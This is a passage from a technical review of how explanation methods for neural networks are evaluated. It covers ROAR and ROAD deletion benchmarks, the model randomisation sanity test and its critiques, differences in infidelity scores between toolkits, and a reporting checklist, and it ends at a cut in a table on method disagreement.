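With a constant replacement value, the ranking of explanation methods under one removal order did not predict the ranking under the other. With interpolation, the two rankings agreed fairly well and retraining barely affected them, so ROAD omits retraining. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 with ROAR, or 0.9% of the time (the paper's text gives 0.7%).

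This evidence is limited because all eight methods are versions of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, and two rankings can agree and both be wrong. Interpolation can also undo the removal if the removed pixels are scattered, because their neighbours supply most of the lost information.

The choice of fill also affects ROAR's best-known result. When Rong and colleagues retrained on CIFAR-10 and filled the removed pixels by interpolation, SmoothGrad ranked first among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, ahead of SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had found the opposite on larger datasets, using the mean colour as the fill. Because the datasets differ, the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the newer one is a reason not to treat the earlier ranking as settled.

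### Smoother heatmaps score better

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo found a bias that affects both benchmarks. They removed pixels from photographs of birds in two random ways, neither of which used any information about a network. When they removed half of each image, a retrained network was 71% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% accurate if they formed a single rectangle. When they removed 90%, the accuracies were 62% and 5%. ROAR would therefore score a random rectangle as a much better explanation than randomly scattered pixels.

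They then blurred the heatmaps of real explanation methods before running the benchmarks. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Many of the differences were small, and the comparisons overlap because they reuse the same datasets and methods. Blurring can also produce a better ranking by averaging out noise, so a higher score after blurring may sometimes be deserved. The rectangles are stronger evidence because no such improvement is possible with them.

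*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own heatmaps improved their ROAR results. The bias may also have helped SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad in the original study. Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely across the image. Song and colleagues recommend reporting heatmap smoothness alongside the scores.

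### Current use and default settings

Researchers still used these tests in 2025 and 2026. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains VMamba image classifiers, runs pixel flipping in both removal orders on 1,000 images. It replaces removed patches with the mean colour, a choice fixed in advance, then repeats the evaluation with blurred patches. Fixing the replacement beforehand prevents researchers from picking whichever one suits their method, and the second run tests whether the result holds with a different replacement. MambaLIFT beat Integrated Gradients with a matching noise baseline under both replacements.

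*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce attributions that score well on deletion and insertion. A good deletion score is then weak evidence that the attributions are faithful, because the network was trained to achieve one. The replacement value also becomes part of the explanation method.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes deletion and insertion among its tests for language models. It removes or adds 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the model's prediction flips, instead of the fall in probability. As a result, a high area under the curve is good for deletion and a low one is good for insertion, which is the reverse of the scoring for images.

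ROAR is also still in use, and Song and colleagues list a 2025 paper on vision transformers among those that adopted it. The computation it requires limits where researchers can apply it, and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* ran it only on CIFAR-10 for this reason. ROAD is easier to use, and Quantus includes its official implementation.

Quantus replaces pixels with black by default in faithfulness correlation, and the pixel-flipping example by Hedström and colleagues also uses black. Users can supply their own replacement function. The pixel-flipping example ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class is among the first replaced, and replacing it raises the output.

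Captum's default baseline of zero, by contrast, can appear greyish, depending on how the user has prepared the images. Someone who computes attributions with Captum and scores them with Quantus, using the default settings of both, may therefore explain the prediction relative to grey but test the explanation by replacing pixels with black.

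## The model randomisation test and its revisions

The model parameter randomisation test randomises a network's parameters and compares the attributions before and after. Unlike deletion tests, which alter the input and measure the output, it doesn't need a value to replace deleted input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to identify explanation methods that hardly depend on what a network has learned. They illustrate the problem with an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture. Its output looked very similar to some methods' heatmaps, although it doesn't use a network.

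### How the test works

1. Compute the attribution for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Compute the attribution for the same image and class again, and measure how similar it is to the first.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an attribution that stays nearly the same after all the weights are randomised can't reflect what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, and got similar results.

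They tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, and two smaller networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, once with signed attributions and once with absolute values. On ImageNet they added two measures from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images, and the other measure compares the directions of their edges.

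| Method | Change in the attribution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | clear | pass |
| Grad-CAM | clear | pass |
| Guided Backprop | almost none | fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Guided Backprop times Grad-CAM) | almost none | fail |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | clear with signs, much smaller with absolute values | mixed |

These pass or fail judgements are based on both measures and visual inspection, and the measures don't always give the same result. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as Guided Backprop's did, yet Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backprop failed.

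In a companion data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, while Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

The architecture is part of the explanation. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. Inside a uniform area the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant there and changes only at an edge, even when the weights are random.

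For methods that multiply by the input, the image itself also shows through. Integrated Gradients on a linear model gives (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · wᵢ, so with random weights it returns the image multiplied by noise. (The formula that Adebayo and colleagues print for this case has an extra factor of ½, which would violate completeness but doesn't affect the argument.)

### Absolute values can reverse the result

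Suppose a trained network computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, and randomisation changes its weights to −3, 2 and −1. At the input (1, 1, 1), gradient times input gives (3, −2, 1) before randomisation and (−3, 2, −1) after. Every feature has switched between evidence for the class and evidence against it, and the rank correlation is −1. After taking absolute values, both attributions are (3, 2, 1) and the correlation is +1. Whether the method passes the test therefore depends on whether absolute values are taken before the comparison.

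In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's group. They argue that the method appeared insensitive to the model's weights because the analysis ignored the signs of the attributions. They also object that the analysis included pixels that get zero attribution because of the baseline. Most MNIST pixels are black, and with a black baseline these pixels get zero attribution whatever the weights are.

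For example, in an image with eight black pixels and two bright ones, the bright pixels might score 2 and 1 with the trained network but 1 and 2 with the random one. The rank correlation would then be 0.98 over all ten pixels but −1 over the two whose scores could change.

Sundararajan and Taly also printed the sum of the scores below each heatmap. By completeness, this sum approximates the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a black image. A rescaled heatmap doesn't show the sum.

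According to a note on the workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), the full study addresses these concerns. The full study reports both versions of the rank correlation and confirms the point about signs. For Integrated Gradients on Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same after randomising only the last layer.

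Adebayo and colleagues maintain, however, that the heatmaps could still mislead a person looking at them, because the outline of the bird in their example remained visible after several blocks of weights had been randomised. They also argue that the sum of the scores doesn't affect how people perceive a picture. The two sides mostly agree on the measurements but disagree about whether the test should apply to the numbers or to the picture. The picture matters for Captum's users because Captum's display function takes absolute values by default.

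### The task can hide a method's dependence on the weights

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can also make a method fail the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct explanation of a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, and the two heatmaps then look alike even if the explanation method depends on the weights. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem, since many show one object in the centre.

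They express this in terms of causal inference. The task affects both the trained network and the images on which researchers evaluate it, so a fair test has to consider several tasks t for the same image x:

effect(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) · (A(x; network trained on t) − A(x; random network))

The original test uses only the ordinary task. The difference for each task is more informative than the sum of the differences, because positive and negative values could cancel.

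Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks for which the heatmaps of a trained and a random network ought to differ:

- In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to tell whether a digit was complete.
- In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- For the third, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first object's group of classes, and the network reached about 77% accuracy.

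On all three tasks, Guided Backprop's heatmaps for the trained network differed clearly from those for the random one. In the last task, the trained network's heatmap marked only the espresso, while the random network's marked both objects. The plain gradient behaved the same way.

The evidence consists of example heatmaps without similarity scores. It refutes the general claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the model, since one clear counterexample is enough, but it doesn't show that Guided Backprop depends on the weights as closely as the gradient does. A method could switch from highlighting two objects to highlighting one and still draw mostly edges within that object. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical result that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input under certain conditions, which gives this possibility some support.

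Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass once the task is suitable, the test may be so easy to pass that it cannot distinguish between the many methods in use.

### Noisy heatmaps and surviving layers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the randomisation test disagreed sharply with a deletion test. For the deletion test, they used three networks and replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred patches. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The order was roughly reversed in the randomisation test.

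One cause is the similarity measure. SSIM multiplies two factors, and the second is

(2·cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where A and B are matching patches of the two heatmaps and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, identical patches give 1. Patches with a covariance of 0.5 give about 0.5, and unrelated patches give about 0. Random noise therefore gets the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may come from it.

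Binder and colleagues also explain why a correct attribution should stay partly the same while only the top layers are random:

- If the lower layers ignore a pixel, no weights above them can make the output depend on it. The pixel should have a score of zero before and after.
- Some networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. If a skip connection contributes 3 to the output and the layer beside it contributes 1, randomising the layer changes only the 1. In a ResNet-34, the outputs before and after such a change were clearly correlated.
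- Large activations usually still dominate after multiplication by random weights. Suppose a neuron receives equal numbers of large and small activations, and the large ones are ten times as big. If the large ones add up to a positive contribution, the small ones exceed it with a probability of only about 3%. But if there are 100 times as many small activations as large ones, the probability is 25%.

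The criticism of SSIM is convincing, and the three arguments are sound for partly randomised networks. But the first and third require some layers to keep their trained weights, and the second applies only to networks with skip connections. So none of the three explains why Guided Backprop's heatmap for Inception v3 barely changed when the whole network was randomised. The architecture and the choice of task are more likely reasons.

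The disagreement with the deletion test is also hard to interpret. Song and colleagues found that smoother heatmaps tend to score better when researchers remove pixels, so the deletion test may be biased towards Guided Backprop and LRP just as SSIM is biased towards noisy gradients. Binder and colleagues concede that deletion isn't a perfect criterion. Five of the six also co-wrote a 2015 paper on LRP, so they have a stake in the outcome.

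They accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations. But they think researchers should use the similarity score only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

### The smooth test averages out the noise

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two new versions of the test, intended to make it suitable for ranking methods. Quantus includes both.

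The smooth version first averages the attributions over N noisy copies of the input, for the trained and the random network separately:

smooth score = similarity( (1/N) Σₖ A(x + εₖ; trained), (1/N) Σₖ A(x + εₖ; random) )

Lower scores are better, as in the original test. Averaging removes much of the noise from the heatmaps, so noise lowers the similarity less. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies, because results changed little beyond that number. Following a suggestion by Binder and colleagues, they also randomise the network from the input layer upwards, which destroys the trained features at the start.

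They compared N = 50 with N = 1 for seven methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The gradient and SmoothGrad did worse with averaging, while Guided Backprop and LRP with the z-plus rule barely changed. This supports the claim that noise had helped the gradient methods. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise at this level explains about a tenth of the gap.

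The smooth test also changes which method is evaluated. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input gives SmoothGrad, so a smooth test of the gradient is an ordinary test of SmoothGrad. Users of the plain gradient still see the noise that the test removes. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noise is arguably a property of the method and that removing it could bias the results.

Anyone who repeats the experiment needs to check the noise level in the code. The paper's supplement gives it as 0.2 divided by the range of the input values, but the usual SmoothGrad rule multiplies 0.2 by the range. For normalised ImageNet images with a range of about 4.4, the first formula gives 0.05 and the second gives 0.88.

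All methods scored better when layers were randomised from the bottom up, including Guided Backprop and z-plus, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation, but the ranking of the methods changed only slightly. Both orders end with the same kind of completely random network, so they can differ only in the earlier steps. In either order, the network's accuracy fell to chance as soon as the first layer was randomised. A network can therefore be useless as a classifier while its heatmaps still resemble the originals.

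### The efficient test measures complexity

The efficient version doesn't compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the attribution becomes:

efficient score = (H(random) − H(trained)) / H(trained)

H is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution's values. The software sorts the values into 100 bins and computes H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. A higher score is better, because a random network's explanation should be less orderly.

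For example, suppose eight pixels fall into three bins, six in one and one in each of the others. The entropy is 0.74. If the random network spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy is 1.39 and the score is 0.88.

This version needs only two attributions per image, and it solves the problem with noise. A method that returns random numbers scores about 0 because both attributions have high entropy. An edge detector also scores about 0 because its output never changes.

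But a method that depends entirely on the weights can also score 0, because a histogram ignores where the values are. Suppose the linear model with weights (3, −2, 1) is given the random weights (1, 3, −2). The gradient equals the weights, so it changes for all three inputs. The histogram still contains the same three values, so the efficient score is 0.

A single extreme value can also distort the entropy if the bins run from the lowest to the highest score. Suppose many pixels have scores spread evenly between −1 and 1. They fill all 100 bins, and the entropy is 4.6. If one more pixel has a score of 100, each bin becomes about 1 wide, nearly all pixels fall into two bins, and the entropy drops to about 0.7.

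Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient test to ten methods and a random attribution on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and ImageNet. The ranking differed greatly from the original test's. Guided Backprop ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the result from 2018, and no method was best on every task.

The random attribution did worse than in the original test, as it should, but it wasn't always last. LRP with the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad each ranked below it in some settings, by small margins. Since a random attribution scores about 0, a method that scores clearly lower must have produced less complex explanations after the network was randomised. That change shows that the method depends on the weights, but it still scores worse than a random attribution, which ignores them.

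They also measured how reliable the three tests are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test gives stable results after small disturbances to the input or the network and different results after large ones. In each of 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods, one of the new versions scored highest, the efficient one in nine and the smooth one in seven. Many of the differences were smaller than the margins of error, and no version scored above 0.74. A high score doesn't prove that a test ranks methods correctly, since a test can give stable results and still measure the wrong thing.

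### Recent use

Researchers still use one name for the original test and its variants. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists the test as a measure of fidelity and describes randomising the whole network, randomising single layers, and randomising in both directions. According to the review, the test can apply to any type of explanation that has a suitable similarity measure.

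Xplique's version randomises the top 25% of the layers by default, according to DEEL's *Model Randomization Metric* page. This leaves most of the trained network in place, so a correct attribution should stay partly the same. The page also treats lower correlations as better, down to −1, so the reversed attribution (−3, 2, −1) counts as a better result than an unrelated one with a correlation of 0.

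*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test from the top down to a new image classifier called HiT. It reports "absolute rank correlation", which could mean either the rank correlation of the absolute values or the absolute value of the rank correlation. For the attributions (2, 2, 1, 1) and (2, −2, 1, −1), the first is 1 and the second is 0. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses. The test can't support that conclusion, because unrelated noise would also produce low similarity.

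### What a pass or a fail establishes

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, provided that the researcher randomised the whole network and compared signed attributions. If the attributions barely change under those conditions, the method shows little or nothing of what the network learned for that task. It may still respond to the architecture, and on another task it may also respond to the weights, as Guided Backprop did with the espresso and the baboon. Similar heatmaps after randomising only the top layers are much weaker evidence of a fault.

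Passing the test shows only that the attributions changed when the weights did. For the network 3x₁ + x₂, a faulty program that swaps the two features would return a gradient of (1, 3) instead of (3, 1). It would pass because its attributions change with the weights, even though it always credits the wrong feature. Two software errors described earlier, Alber's missing division and a missing DeepLIFT rule in Captum, can also pass because the attributions still depend on the weights.

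## One metric in four implementations, and what a study must report

Evaluation toolkits can return very different scores for the same metric. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, a survey by Le, Nauta and colleagues presented at the IJCAI conference in 2023, compared four programs that compute infidelity, a metric of faithfulness. They scored the same Integrated Gradients attribution at 1.21, 2.36, 5,735 and 24,780.

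### What 17 toolkits measured

Le and colleagues searched GitHub on 1 December 2022 and found 48 repositories. They also checked the NeurIPS 2022 conference programme and the first two pages of results from general web searches. They dropped repositories with neither a paper nor an adequate README file, and then every toolkit without a metric for explanations. Of the 17 that remained, 12 only evaluate explanations, as Quantus does. The other five are explanation libraries, such as Captum and InterpretDL, that include some metrics.

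The toolkits contained 86 metrics. Of these, 52 apply to heatmaps and 51 to lists of feature scores, and many apply to both. Only seven apply to explanations that mark a region, two to decision rules, and two to prototypes (typical examples). Eleven toolkits supported images, nine supported tables, and only one each supported graphs and time series.

The survey sorts the metrics by twelve criteria for a good explanation, which Nauta and others had proposed earlier. Most metrics measure faithfulness, stability or agreement with what people know about the subject. No toolkit measured any of these five:

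- how complex the interactions between features in the explanation are
- the format and structure of the explanation
- whether it includes probabilities or other information about uncertainty
- whether it is relevant to the user's needs
- how far the user can interact with it or control it

Le and colleagues suggest that user studies suit the last three better than automatic metrics do. Quantus covered the most criteria, six, and eight toolkits covered only one. These counts are for the software as it was in 2022, and at least Quantus has added metrics since.

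Even matching metrics across toolkits is error-prone. Le and colleagues list "Avg-Sensitivity" in Quantus and "Sensitivity" in Captum as the same metric, but Captum's version takes the largest change in the attribution instead of the average.

### How infidelity works

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced the metric. It perturbs the input many times and compares the change in output that the attribution predicts with the actual change:

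infidelity = average over I of ( Σ Iᵢaᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

Here I is a random perturbation, aᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and lower scores are better. The user chooses the distribution of I.

For the three-input network from Captum's introduction, for example, Integrated Gradients gave the attribution (−0.592, −1.550, −1.007) at the input (0.296, 0.517, 0.252). The attribution correctly predicts the change in output for five of the seven ways to set one or more inputs to zero. The other two set x₁ to zero but keep x₃, which activates the hidden neuron h₂ and makes the output 0.5 lower than predicted. The infidelity is therefore 2 × 0.5² / 7, or about 0.07.

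The units of the perturbation must match the attribution method. For a gradient, Iᵢ must be the amount by which feature i changed. Integrated Gradients already multiplies by that amount, so Iᵢ must be 1 for a removed feature and 0 for the others. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing local attributions, such as the gradient, separately from global ones, such as Integrated Gradients.

Mixing them up can change the score greatly. The gradient in the example is (−2, −3, −4), and multiplying it by the input gives exactly the attribution above, so both contain the same information. With the correct units, both have an infidelity of 0.07. If a program uses ones and zeros for the gradient as well, the gradient's infidelity rises to 14.2, about 200 times as high.

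### The perturbation decides which attribution is best

For a given distribution of perturbations, finding the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares problem. Yeh and colleagues show that several known methods give the solution for particular distributions. The last column applies their results to the two-feature network, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), at (1, 1).

| Perturbation | Method with the lowest infidelity | Attribution at (1, 1) |
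|---|---|---|
| a tiny change to one feature at a time | gradient | (0, 0) |
| one feature at a time set to zero | occlusion | (0, 0) |
| all features set to zero together | any method that satisfies completeness | any pair that sums to 1 |
| random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) |

If the three possible removals are weighted equally, the best attribution is (⅓, ⅓), which none of these methods returns. The choice of perturbation therefore determines which method scores best on the metric.

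Yeh and colleagues also checked infidelity against human judgement. They trained two classifiers on images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, so that one classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and guessed which half the classifier used. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimises infidelity, 53% with Integrated Gradients, 50% with a smoothed gradient and 47% with the plain gradient. This order matches the infidelity scores, but each method received only 32 guesses, so the last three differ by one correct guess each. The perturbation also removed exactly one half of the image, and people were choosing between those same halves. The experiment supports infidelity when the perturbation fits the user's question, but gives little evidence about other perturbations.

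### One handwritten digit, four programs

Le and colleagues took one MNIST image and the classifier from the original infidelity paper. They computed attributions with Integrated Gradients, GradientShap and Saliency (the gradient), and scored them with the original code and three toolkits, all at default settings. They left out a fourth toolkit, XAI-Bench, because its required data format wasn't specified.

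| Program | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency ÷ Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

All four programs rank the methods in the same order, but the gaps between the methods' scores vary. In Captum, GradientShap is much closer to Saliency than to Integrated Gradients, but in the other three it is closer to Integrated Gradients. Le and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't compare values from different toolkits, but that comparisons within one toolkit are still useful.

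One image is enough for the first conclusion, because a single case can show that the programs disagree, but it can't show that the order of methods is stable. The averages that Yeh and colleagues report suggest that the order varies between datasets. On MNIST, gradient times input had an infidelity of 2.38 and Integrated Gradients had 1.88. On the colour images of CIFAR-10 they were nearly tied, at 15.99 and 16.03. Guided backpropagation tied with gradient times input on MNIST but beat the other two methods on ImageNet, with 0.15 against 0.25 and 0.24.

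The single digit also looks unusual compared with the averages. Yeh and colleagues found that the gradient's infidelity on MNIST was 1.3 to 1.5 times that of Integrated Gradients when they compared methods of the same type, while the original code gave a ratio of 8.3 for this digit. Le and colleagues compared Saliency, a local method, with two methods that are normally global, so mismatched units may explain some of the difference.

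### Different perturbations

Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the toolkits' different default perturbations. The table shows the settings in the toolkits' current code or documentation, which may differ from those in the versions they tested (Quantus 0.3.1, Captum 0.5.0 and InterpretDL 2.4.1).

| Toolkit | Perturbation | Samples | Rescales the attribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | black squares, 4 pixels wide | 10 | only on request, by its largest value |
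| Captum | none: the user has to supply a function | 10 | only on request |
| InterpretDL | grey squares, 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide, on an image enlarged to 224 pixels | 1,235 squares | always |

MNIST digits have a black background, so a black square in an empty corner changes nothing. InterpretDL's grey square does change the input there, so it also tests how the network responds to the background.

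For a linear model with weights w, the size of the perturbation affects only the scale of the scores. The predicted change is Σ Iᵢaᵢ and the actual change is Σ Iᵢwᵢ, so the error is Σ Iᵢ(aᵢ − wᵢ). Multiplying every perturbation by c multiplies the error by c and the infidelity by c². Raising the noise from 0.003 to 0.3 makes every score 10,000 times as high, so the order of the methods and the ratios between their scores stay the same.

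The ratios in the experiment range from 1.3 to 216, so a difference in scale can't fully explain them. The shape of the perturbation also matters, even for a linear model. Suppose one attribution is wrong by +1 and −1 at two neighbouring pixels, and another is wrong by +0.5 at both. If the program removes one pixel at a time, the first attribution has an infidelity of 1 and the second has 0.25. If it removes a square covering both pixels, the first attribution's errors cancel, so its infidelity is 0, while the second's is 1.

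With a nonlinear model, changing only the size of the perturbation can reverse the ranking of two attributions. At (1, 1), halving both features of the two-feature network leaves the output at 1. The attribution (0, 0) predicts this exactly, while (0.5, 0.5) predicts a fall of 0.5 and gets an infidelity of 0.25. Setting both features to zero lowers the output by 1, which (0.5, 0.5) predicts exactly, while (0, 0) gets an infidelity of 1. The cause is saturation, as it was for gradient times input.

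### Rescaling, and defaults that don't exist

Another likely cause, which Le and colleagues don't mention, is in the last column of the table. InterpretDL multiplies each attribution by a factor β before scoring it, and comments in its code say that the original program does the same:

β = average of (predicted change × actual change) / average of (predicted change)²

The rescaling factor is the one that minimizes infidelity. A rescaled attribution therefore never has higher infidelity than an all-zero attribution, whose infidelity is the average squared change in output. Without rescaling, scores have no upper limit. This fits the experiment, where the two programs that rescale gave scores from 1 to 14 and the other two gave scores in the thousands or millions.

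Rescaling also reduces the effect of mismatched units. In the three-input example, it lowers the gradient's score from 14.2 to 0.14 and Integrated Gradients' score from 0.07 to 0.06, so the ratio between them falls from about 200 to about 2. The experiment shows a similar pattern, with ratios of 8 and 6 in the programs that rescale and 216 in Quantus. Captum's ratio of 1.3 doesn't fit this pattern, but it isn't clear which perturbation produced it.

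However, rescaling hides errors. An attribution that is 32 times too large, like the output of Alber's code, gets the same score as the correct one. So does an attribution with every sign reversed, because β is then negative and restores the signs.

In the Quantus and Captum rows, which use no rescaling, the order of the methods may mostly reflect how large their attribution values are. The square root of Quantus's score for Saliency is about 2,300, so the predicted and actual changes in the output typically differed by about that much, while the raw outputs of a small digit classifier are usually in the tens. If the output never changed by more than 50, an attribution of all zeros would have scored at most 2,500, better than all three methods in both rows.

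The phrase "default settings" also doesn't fully describe the setup for two of the toolkits. Captum's current code has no default perturbation, and Le and colleagues don't name the function they used. They probably didn't use the example in Captum's documentation, which adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003, because with such weak noise, a score of 5,735 would require the attribution to differ from the gradient by about 900 per pixel.

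InterpretDL enlarges the image to 224 by 224 pixels, but a network built for MNIST's 28 by 28 pixel images normally can't accept that size. Without the enlargement, even the smallest square is bigger than the image. Unless version 2.4.1 worked differently, Le and colleagues must have adapted the network or the code.

Other toolkits choose perturbations differently. BEExAI adds noise with a set standard deviation to the input, and attribench requires the user to supply the perturbations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes the distribution of perturbations in its formal definition of the metric. By that definition, the four programs compute different metrics under the same name.

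### A checklist for attribution studies

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten things a study should report. They present it as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, not an agreed standard.

1. The model, its training data and the exact output explained, such as a raw score or a probability.
2. What counts as a feature, how features are grouped, and any changes to the scores before display.
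3. The baseline, or the distribution from which baselines come.
4. What it means for a feature to be absent.
5. The path or sampling design, with the number of steps or samples.
6. The axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't.
7. Approximation error, random seeds and variance.
8. The result of at least one randomisation test.
9. At least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability.
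10. Known weaknesses of the method that could affect the study.

The fourth item is easy to overlook. Suppose a model computes f = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, where both average 0. If the software fills in absent features with training values drawn independently of the present features, x₁ gets a Shapley value equal to the whole output and x₂ gets zero. If the software instead infers absent features from those that are present, it can infer x₁ from x₂, so each gets half the output. Both results are correct Shapley values, so a study that reports only that it used Shapley values doesn't specify which ones it computed.

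The checklist doesn't ask for the library's name or version. Le and colleagues ask for both, and they recommend giving the metric's settings and using several metrics. Versions alone aren't enough. In their own experiment they list the version of every toolkit, but someone who installed Captum 0.5.0 would still need to know which perturbation function to write.

The checklist also leaves metric settings to the author's judgement, and its worked examples show the risk. One reports "infidelity = 0.012 at Gaussian noise σ = 0.1" for an attribution of a credit-risk model that has income as a feature. Noise of 0.1 is negligible if income is in dollars, but it is a tenth of a standard deviation if income is standardised. The reported line also omits the number of samples and whether the program rescaled the attribution. The attribution method, TreeSHAP, returns global attributions, for which Captum's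 documentation recommends binary perturbations instead of noise.

### A sample report

The report below describes the Integrated Gradients attribution for the three-input network. The software version is only an example. The last column shows whether the same information would have helped a reader understand the discrepancies between the four programs.

| Item | Sample entry | Helpful in the four-program experiment? |
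|---|---|---|
| Model and weights | network from Captum's introduction, weights as printed there, evaluation mode | partly: would show whether the network was adapted for InterpretDL |
| Output explained | first output, raw score without softmax | partly: the size of the output affects the score |
| Input and features | (0.296, 0.517, 0.252), three separate features | partly: would show the range and size of the image |
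| Baseline | zero for every feature | no: all programs scored the same attributions |
| Method and parameters | Integrated Gradients, 50 steps, Gauss–Legendre, multiplied by input minus baseline | yes: would show which attributions are local and which are global |
| Library and version | Captum 0.9.0 for the attribution, own code for the metric | yes: defaults differ between toolkits and can change between versions |
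| Seed | none, because no step is random | partly: matters if Captum's 10 perturbations were random |
| Post-processing | none, signs kept | yes: absolute values would change the predicted effects |
| Metric settings | infidelity over all seven ways to set features to zero, equal weights, binary perturbation, no rescaling: 0.07 | yes: the main cause |
| Uncertainty | convergence delta 0.0000002, no sampling error in the metric, one input only | yes: would warn against generalising from one image |

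Post-processing is on the list because the Saliency example in Quantus's documentation takes absolute values. In the earlier four-pixel network, f = 6x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄, this changes the last attribution from −1 to 1. Replacing the fourth pixel with 0 then has a predicted effect of 1 but an actual effect of −1, adding a squared error of 4. Le and colleagues don't state whether they kept the signs. If they took absolute values, some of Saliency's poor scores come from that step rather than the gradient.

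If a larger study uses random perturbations, its uncertainty entry should also give the spread of the metric's scores across several seeds and across images.

Le and colleagues also ask developers to compare their toolkits with each other and with a metric's original code. The three-input network could serve as a first test, because anyone can calculate the expected scores by hand. With the settings in the table, a correct program should return about 0.07 without rescaling and 0.06 with it.

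## OpenXAI and MetaQuantus: when rankings disagree

Two explanation methods can give conflicting accounts of one prediction, and the metrics that might settle the conflict often rank the methods differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers recruited mainly through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so the figures describe regular users of such methods, not data scientists in general.

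### Measuring agreement

Nearly all the interviewees (24 of 25) thought it pointless to compare the attribution values themselves, because each method has its own scale. They looked at the top five to ten features instead, and at their order and signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

where each list ranks features by absolute value. Suppose a credit model uses income, debt, age and savings, and two methods return (5, −4, 2, 1) and (3, 6, −1, 2). With k = 3, one list is income, debt, age and the other is debt, income, savings.

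| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
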